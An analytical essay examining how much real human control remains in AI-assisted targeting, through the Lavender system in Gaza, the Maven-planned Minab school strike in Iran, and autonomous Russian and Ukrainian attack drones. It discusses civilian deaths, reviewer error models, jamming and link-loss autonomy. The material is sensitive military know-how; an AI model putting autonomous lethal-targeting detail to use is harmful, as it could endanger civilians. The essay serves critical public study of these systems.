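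Israel had reasons to hurry. A senior officer told Kingsley that the country's leaders believed they faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, an Arabic summary of an opinion piece by the Israeli-published commentator Amy Neustein, adds the need to pressure Hamas to release the hostages, and American and European demands for a shorter war. These are strong reasons to act quickly against a rocket crew or a senior commander, but much weaker reasons to act quickly against a junior militant at home whom, by B.'s account, Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. Unlike a crew facing an incoming missile, an army with too few reviewers can also slow down by attacking fewer people.

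According to TRT Haber's summary of +972's reporting, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also pressed for more targets. Two days into the war, when the chief of staff told the cabinet that the military had struck 1,500 targets, Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

### Was it autonomous in practice?

Human Rights Watch does not count these tools as autonomous weapons, because a human separately decides on each attack and carries it out. Amoroso and colleagues call human approval a "procedural façade of control" when the human has no real chance to catch a failure. Both descriptions can be right, because a human can decide on an attack without being able to catch such a failure.

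If a program that recognises male voices had replaced B., it would have approved almost the same names. So the process he described was close to autonomous at the step of deciding who was a militant.

People had more influence over the other steps. They set the threshold, chose whom to track, estimated the civilian deaths, selected the bomb and flew the aircraft. From November 2023 the military also tightened some rules, halving the number of civilians officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. Approvals would also have stopped if the reviewers had stopped work.

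Amoroso and colleagues attribute the officers' deference partly to automation bias, which laboratory experiments have also found, and partly to fear of blame. An officer who wrongly overrides the software is personally responsible, while one who follows it can blame the software. This is plausible, but B. and his colleagues already knew that Lavender made mistakes. One source told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically", meaning that the army had accepted a certain number in advance. Amoroso and colleagues recommend training officers to be more sceptical, but this would do little when the procedure required them only to check for a male voice.

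### Compared with human targeting

Defenders of Lavender argue that critics should compare it with people working without software, who also make mistakes. B. had "more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend" two days earlier. Neustein argues that relying on human checks alone in so little time might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. There is no published error rate for Israeli analysts working unaided, so Lavender may well have been more accurate per name than exhausted and grieving people working at the same speed.

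But accuracy per name is a sufficient measure only if the army would have attacked the same people anyway. Abraham's sources said that before this war the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that it built a list of a few dozen through a long process of cross-checking. If analysts had produced 300 targets by hand and got 10 per cent wrong, they would have misidentified 30 people, compared with 3,700 on Lavender's list at the same error rate. To keep the number at 30, Lavender would have had to be wrong less than once in a thousand names.

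If the sample was accurate, the longer list also contained about 33,000 real militants, whom the law of war allows an army to attack. Knowing the software's accuracy is not enough to judge whether attacking them was justified, because that depends on how much each strike achieved and how many civilians it killed.

Amoroso and colleagues go further and argue that Israel broke the law, because by accepting a known error rate of 10 per cent it accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack. This conclusion is hasty, since every method of targeting has some error rate and measuring it doesn't make the method unlawful. The duty to take feasible precautions gives them a stronger argument. Some Israeli units in the same war waited to hear a man talk about his own role before they treated him as a militant, so a better check was feasible at least some of the time.

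Those units are also the most useful comparison, because they too used software but checked its results properly. Nobody has published how many mistakes they caught. If their method caught half of Lavender's errors, using it on the whole list would have kept 1,850 wrongly marked people from being approved as targets. It would also have taken longer and missed some real militants, since not all of them discuss their role on the phone.

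## The Minab school strike and human approval at the end of a long chain

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, on land that had once been part of the base. Unlike the mistaken names in Gaza, which the software produced, the mistake at Minab was already in American target records. Neither an AI-assisted planning system nor a series of human reviewers caught it.

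The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters interviewed officials directly involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, who said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, on a day when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. The officials spoke anonymously and could share only part of what they knew, so nobody outside the military can check their version against the inquiry's evidence.

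Reported death tolls differ, partly because news outlets give two versions of a figure from Iranian state media. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), gives it as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NHPR, gives it as 168 people in total, most of them children.

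Other counts are lower. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. These groups may have used some of the same evidence, but a total near 156 looks more likely than 182. Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths, has published the victims' names and ages, as it explains in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

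### What Maven does

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) traces the system to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to make computers recognise people and vehicles in images and drone video. Google worked on the project but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place.

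The military calls the sequence from intelligence to attack the "kill chain". Military Times and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describe what Maven contributes to it. Bloomberg lists the people who traditionally take part.

| Step | What Maven does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines more than 150 inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals | Maintain the databases of known sites |
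| Identify | Classifies objects and suggests possible targets | Check the intelligence and the images |
| Rank | Orders the targets by importance | Set the aims of the campaign |
| Match | Suggests weapons and drafts a strike plan | Review the plan and its legality |
| Approve | Makes no decision | A commander decides what to attack and when |
| Launch | Makes no decision | A crew fires the missile |

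A human was therefore in the loop for the decision to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of its role differ. Military Times writes that Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller job, scanning and summarising documents. Neither article establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

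Military Times also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures matter a great deal when the software is looking for a camouflaged launcher, but they are less relevant to Minab, because nobody needed software to find that building. Albergotti's sources say the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that analysts choose in advance and keep on a list that Central Command has built up over decades.

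### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and used social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the site's entry there stayed the same. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing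 deficiencies in 2020. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

Old satellite images may have contributed to the strike, though the accounts are hard to reconcile. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used imagery about seven years old, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that the school did not appear in it. But an image from 2019 should have shown the fence, the entrance and the pitch. Either the imagery was older than reported, or someone looked at it and did not recognise a school, in which case newer images might not have helped.

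It is also uncertain what the planners thought they were attacking. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the building was on file as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that the building had been identified as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the planners had confused the two. The UN mission wrote that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Bloomberg's account does not mention a commander. If that intelligence existed, someone had looked at recent information about the site and still missed the school, which would be harder to blame on an old database.

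### The checks that remained

US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally also review each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new images if something looked odd. They did not know whether anyone had asked for a comparison at Minab.

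The Pentagon had also dismantled most of a programme to protect civilians, which it had built up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the programme's specialists mapped where civilians were and proposed less risky ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials cited by Bloomberg attribute this both to the cuts and to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning.

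The team might still have missed the school, but its specialists would have had a better chance of finding it than another reviewer of the target file, because their work required them to look at who lived, worked or studied nearby.

The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that planners also had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Three days of round-the-clock work would have allowed about four minutes per target, or about 43 minutes if ten teams worked in parallel. Lavender's reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a name, so 43 minutes would be much longer, and certainly enough for an internet search. But no account gives the number of teams, so the real time per target could have been much shorter.

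The shortage of time was also partly a choice. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a serious reason to hit many targets at once. But the attacking military already had the building on file and could have checked it at any time since 2019. Leaving one doubtful building off a list of a thousand would also have weakened the attack very little.

### What the last approver could see

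Five groups normally examine a target before the launch crew receives it: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to weapons), lawyers and commanders. They provide five separate safeguards only if each has its own chance of finding an error.

Suppose there is a probability *q* that evidence of the school reaches the reviewers at all. If it does, each of *n* reviewers notices it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the mistake survives is:

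Survival = (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing the evidence, the results are:

| Chance that the evidence reaches the reviewers (*q*) | Mistake survives one reviewer | Mistake survives five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 52% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Five reviewers are a very good safeguard if they can see the evidence, but almost useless otherwise. At Minab, the analyst's note was in a separate tool, so the later reviewers mostly checked a plan against the same wrong entry. A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target will correctly say yes. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the classification stayed high at every stage. Each approval probably made the next reviewer more confident without adding any evidence. Admiral Less's agreement to the Vincennes's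 attack had the same weakness.

CNN's reporting suggests that the commander at the end of the chain had more reason to refuse than this account implies. Three sources told CNN that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian entries were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets.

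The warning that the entry was old gave commanders a reason to ask for a new photograph before they approved the strike. It did not show that the building was a school, and if hundreds of entries carried the same warning, it would have done little to single out Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had the authority and a reason to wait, and the approval failed because they chose not to check.

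Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. So some reviewers may have lacked both the time and the skill to question an entry.

### Human records or reliance on Maven?

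When Albergotti published his explanation on 18 March, CNN had already reported that Central Command relied on outdated intelligence, according to Military Times. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. He argued that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge.

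The history of the database entry supports Albergotti's account of where the error began. His claim about AI is weaker. A program that searched the internet might well have found the school, but the military was already using an AI-assisted system, and no one discovered the school through it.

Bloomberg also reported in its September reconstruction that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

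If Bloomberg's officials are right, this was automation bias, because staff took the absence of an alert to mean the data were sound when Maven was apparently not checking them. The evidence is thin, since no published account gives the number of staff who believed this or establishes that any of them handled the Minab entry. It also seems to conflict with CNN's report that the warnings existed and commanders bypassed them. Both accounts could be true if junior staff expected alerts and senior officers bypassed them.

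Even if people made every factual error, Maven may still have mattered because it sped up the work. Officials told Bloomberg that it cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. As with Lavender, a longer list leads to more wrong attacks even if it is no less accurate. Without Maven, planners might have attacked fewer targets, or they might have spent longer preparing the same thousand.

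The two explanations therefore concern different failures. The school was on the list because of poor human records, and reliance on Maven may be part of the reason nobody removed it.

### The inquiries

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources said that by early July commanders had still not ordered the third stage, a fuller review of the intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually conducts. A US official told Cohen that an independent inquiry had replaced it. A general from outside Central Command ran that inquiry and submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent, and Central Command then held on to it.

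In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but it was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Learning from the result is one of Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor, and officers cannot do it if they don't know what went wrong.

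The UN mission published its findings in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the strike was not a missile that missed the base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The summary could mislead, because the mission did not conclude that the planners knew it was a school. It found that they acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and called this more than negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of an indiscriminate attack.

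The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response addressed the evidence about how the building got on the list. If accurate, CNN's report that warnings were bypassed would support the finding of recklessness better than Bloomberg's account of reviewers who were confident and wrong.

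### More checking by AI

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a second Bloomberg report, says the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

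Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it gives reviewers evidence that does not come from the target database. This raises *q* in the formula above, and at Minab *q* mattered far more than the number of reviewers.

The changes also give Maven the job that some staff had wrongly believed it was already doing. Their trust will now have a better basis, but it may also grow. Suppose a list contains ten dangerous errors and people working alone would catch half of them. If the software catches eight and people check just as carefully as before, one error gets through on average. If people stop checking because they rely on the software, two get through, compared with five without the software. But if the software catches only three and people stop checking, seven get through. Relying on the software could still save lives if it catches more errors than the human checks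 it replaces, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it does.

Two weaknesses from before the strike remain. Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so a planner could encounter the same wrong entry again unless someone corrects it by hand. Commanders can also presumably still ignore an alert. A rule against attacking a flagged target until a named analyst has resolved the flag would make alerts binding, but no such rule appears in the published descriptions of the changes.

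### Earlier uses of Maven

The hope behind these changes is that AI will reduce civilian deaths. The evidence from Maven's earlier use is limited and not very encouraging.

Maven may have contributed to a different kind of mistake in Syria in 2019, during the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it to be a threat.

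Central Command first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in 2024, after attacks in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those attacks killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish that Maven contributed to his death.

Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, looks for a wider pattern in Somalia. According to Manson, Maven arrived there in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. The military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so the study relates civilian harm to Maven's introduction instead of comparing strikes with and without it. Its title says that harm increased, while its subtitle says, more cautiously, that there is no evidence Maven reduced it.

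The evidence better supports the cautious claim. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the US air campaign there grew, so civilian harm could have risen without Maven. Maven could even have prevented some deaths while the total went up. The 2017 software also had a narrower function than the system Central Command used against Iran. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and what each reviewer saw before approving them, but the Pentagon has released neither.

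## Attack drones in Ukraine that finish the attack without a radio link

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine watches the target through an onboard camera and can turn away until the last second, whereas the people who approved the attack at Minab knew the building from a database. Few weapons give a human more control, but this control depends on a radio link, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam each other's links. Engineers have responded by having software on the drone carry out more of the attack.

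By the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed in Ukraine, according to officials cited by The Cipher Brief. It also reports that full autonomy is still rare, and that most drones use software to navigate through jamming or to steer the last part of the flight.

### Why jamming favours software

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that the drone uses. The pilot loses control when the noise reaching the drone drowns out the pilot's signal. In open air, both fade with the square of the distance, so:

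Noise/signal = (jammer's power/power of the pilot's transmitter) × (distance to pilot/distance to jammer)²

Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the target, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter stands beside the target.

| Distance left to the target | Noise compared with the pilot's signal |
|---|---|
| 5 km | Equal |
| 1 km | 81 times as strong |
| 200 m | About 2,400 times as strong |

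Real radios can tolerate some noise and change frequency, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. The link is weakest in the last stretch, when the pilot most needs it to aim. Even without a jammer, trees or buildings can block the signal as the drone dives.

The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which software steers the final part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it. In earlier AI-guided drones, an operator confirmed the target and the software flew only the last few hundred yards, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. The pilot gives up the chance to call off the attack during those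 ten seconds, but jamming would often have removed that chance anyway.

### What the person still chooses

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, while in other designs the person chooses something broader, such as a place to attack or an area to search.

| A person chooses | The software | Mode while the link works | Mode without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Follows it and completes the dive | In the loop, and the pilot can still abort | In the loop, but nobody can abort |
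| A place, such as a petrol station | Picks an object there | On the loop, if someone can veto the attack | Out of the loop for the choice of object |
| An area and the kinds of target | Searches the area and attacks what it recognises | On the loop, if someone can veto the attack | Out of the loop |

Some of Ukraine's new interceptors belong in the first row. Outlook India reports that, according to the country's defence ministry, an operator selects an incoming Shahed (a long-range attack drone) and gives the command to engage it, after which the interceptor can guide itself. The same article points out that resistance to jamming does not make a drone autonomous. A drone can navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures and still need a person to choose the target.

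Someone always decides where to send the drone, so choosing a place and choosing an area differ only in degree. This difference became important in a dispute over an attack on a petrol station.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Molniya is a cheap aircraft built from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam.

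Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, had already warned about these drones. On 1 July he reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. Two days later, according to the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal, he said that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer protected people. Many detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, so they cannot warn people about a drone that sends none. Without a radio link, the attacker also cannot call off the attack.

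In August the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic specialists. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The memory was unencrypted, so they could see terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

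Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russian operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station. Its software, which could recognise objects such as propane tanks, was supposed to choose the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

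Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that Ukrainian commanders concluded the drone was fully autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

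### The same facts, two classifications

The commanders' classification depends on what counts as the target. If the target was a propane tank, no person selected it or could stop the attack, so the human was out of the loop. But if the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose where to hit it. The drone could then count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, with the station's tanks as the group of targets the operator selected.

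How far the software could look for a target would help to settle the question. Головне в Україні's *NYT*, another Ukrainian summary, says the software had learned to recognise petrol stations too. It might therefore have been able to pick a different station if it had been free to search the city. The average number of other objects it could choose is roughly:

Alternatives = *d* × π*r*²

Here *d* is the number of recognisable objects per square kilometre, and *r* is how far from the programmed point the drone may search. With an invented density of five such objects per square kilometre:

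| Search radius | Other objects the software could choose |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.04 |
| 500 m | 4 |
| 2 km | 63 |

If the radius is 50 metres, the person who typed in the coordinates has almost certainly chosen the target, but at 2 km they have chosen only a neighbourhood, even though the code could be identical apart from that number.

The reported facts fit the smaller radius better, because operators sent the drone to a particular station. The term "fully autonomous" is fair for the last step of the attack but misleading for the attack as a whole. In the New York Times's account, people selected the station and the drone missed it. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says instead that the drone "independently selected and struck" the station.

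The distinction also affects what a human on the loop could have prevented. A pilot with working video might have steered around the apartment building. But the people who launched the drone had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, so they probably would not have vetoed the attack. The victims died because the drone hit a wall, and there is no evidence that its software misidentified them.

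### What wreckage can prove

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch | Whether software chose the target or the drone flew to fixed coordinates |
| A powerful small computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | What the computer was doing |
| Stored images of terrain | It could navigate without satellite signals | Who chose the destination |
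| A list of objects to attack | It could pick out objects of those kinds | Where it could search, and whether it picked one in this attack |

The Nvidia computer is the best-known evidence, but it is some of the weakest by itself. Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that in June 2025 Ukraine recovered a Shahed with the same kind of computer and a radio modem that let Russian operators control it by hand from up to 150 km away. Jackson (2026) found in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* that Ukraine's public database of recovered components includes Nvidia parts from reconnaissance drones.

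People can also draw different conclusions from similar hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that a Ukrainian general called an upgraded Shahed with a Jetson Orin computer a "digital predator" that chose the most valuable target by itself. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian military intelligence experts took apart a Shahed with a Jetson computer and described functions the computer could support, such as target recognition and terminal guidance. The experts' description is closer to what someone can learn by dismantling a computer.

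The missing antenna is better evidence, particularly because some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. On a burnt wreck, the antenna might have been destroyed. Both armies also steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but investigators would probably notice the spool. The intact drones and the radio silence together are strong evidence that nobody was controlling this type of drone in flight.

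The evidence about the drone that killed three people is weaker. Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times the wreckage of two drones of this type, but Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Some of the computers that investigators examined came from the July attack, and others came from intact test drones. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drones choose their own targets, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons that kill civilians. However, Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its computers.

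Investigators would need the drone's mission settings to establish how far it could search, what confidence level the software required before attacking, and what the drone did if it recognised nothing. A flight log could show whether it had picked an object before it crashed. Meduza and Tom's Hardware describe the terrain images and the list of objects, but neither mentions mission settings or a flight log.

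Investigators have a similar difficulty with the V2U, an earlier Russian attack drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and infers from their behaviour in battle that they select targets independently. But a drone that dives at a truck may have recognised the truck or may have been flying to preset coordinates, and observers on the ground can rarely tell which from a single attack.

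### The ten "Terminator" drones

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim that Ukraine had already used autonomous drones to kill people. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former games entrepreneur who founded the drone company Aero Center. At a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, he described a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

According to Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". Nobody received video or could intervene. The unit then sent piloted drones to check the results. HuffPost Greece reports that he mentioned "a couple of soldiers"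 and a truck.

If this is true, the human was out of the loop, because people chose an area, the drones chose the targets, and nobody could stop them. That would make it a clearer case than Zaporizhzhia, but the evidence is much weaker. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself, and no recording shows the drones hitting anyone. Piloted drones could find bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front, artillery or another drone might have hit them.

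The company's founder had a reason to publicize the test, since a drone manufacturer benefits from a reputation for advanced weapons, especially while companies are discussing looser rules with the government. He also had some reason to keep quiet, because he was admitting to something the Ukrainian government prohibits. The test may well have happened, but his second-hand account alone does not confirm that it killed anyone.

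Some later reports were less cautious. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) presented the test as the first autonomous killing of humans. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, reported confirmed victims, but the only confirmation it described was the inspection by piloted drones. It also mentioned a 2021 UN report that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked autonomously in Libya, though nobody has confirmed any deaths in that case.

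### The Ukrainian case for autonomy

Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone operators behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Frontline units have about 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they are supposed to have. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, wanted to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

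Ukraine also has many more drones than people to fly them. It allocated $2.8 billion to buy drones in 2025. The cheapest cost about $400, and at that price the money would buy seven million, or about 19,000 a day. A piloted drone needs someone's full attention during the attack, while one that finds its own target needs someone only to prepare and launch it. In experiments, one person could supervise about a dozen vehicles at most, but that limit doesn't apply to drones that nobody supervises after launch.

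These arguments support different remedies. Flying drones from a distant city would protect operators and keep a human in control, if the link worked. Terminal guidance would deal with jamming in the last few hundred metres. Only a shortage of operators, or jamming so widespread that no pilot can get a drone near enough to choose a target, gives a strong reason for letting the software choose.

Competition with adversaries adds to the pressure to reduce human control. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a reason to expect such weapons and prepare defences against them, but it does not by itself show that they work better than piloted ones. Glavcom reports that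 Anthony King, who studies warfare at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war.

The two cases provide little evidence of how well automatic targeting performs. If each target Kokhanovskyy mentioned took one drone, about seven of his ten drones had no reported hit. The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall. Even a good hit rate would not measure how often the software attacks the wrong thing, which depends heavily on where people send it.

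Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for military. On a stretch of front with 95 military vehicles and five civilian ones, it would pick about 86 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones on average. In a town with five military vehicles and 95 civilian ones, it would pick an average of 4.5 military vehicles and 1.9 civilian ones, so about 30 per cent of its targets would be civilian. The case for using these drones in Ukraine is therefore much stronger on an evacuated part of the front than in a city.

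Even there, a drone that can recognise soldiers may still attack unlawfully, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target but may look much the same to a camera as one who is still fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict others. Outlook India also reports the committee's concern that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will hit, or when.

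Ukraine's position is not entirely clear. Glavcom reports that the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and an officer from another drone unit said his soldiers always keep an operator in the loop. But Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in a test of a system that selected its own targets. The ministry may have exempted tests or attacks on equipment, or it may already be loosening the rule. Nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks.

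### When losing the link changes the mode

A drone that loses its link can turn back, crash, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or look for a target by itself. Its designers have to choose one of these in advance, and their choice determines how much control people keep over the drone in battle.

A weapon that attacks unless its operator vetoes the attack will go ahead if the operator is cut off, so an enemy can move the operator from on the loop to out of the loop by jamming the radio link. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. The Russian news site Rambler mentions a Russian drone that will be able to pursue a target by itself if it loses contact, which is a much smaller change in human control if a person has already picked the target.

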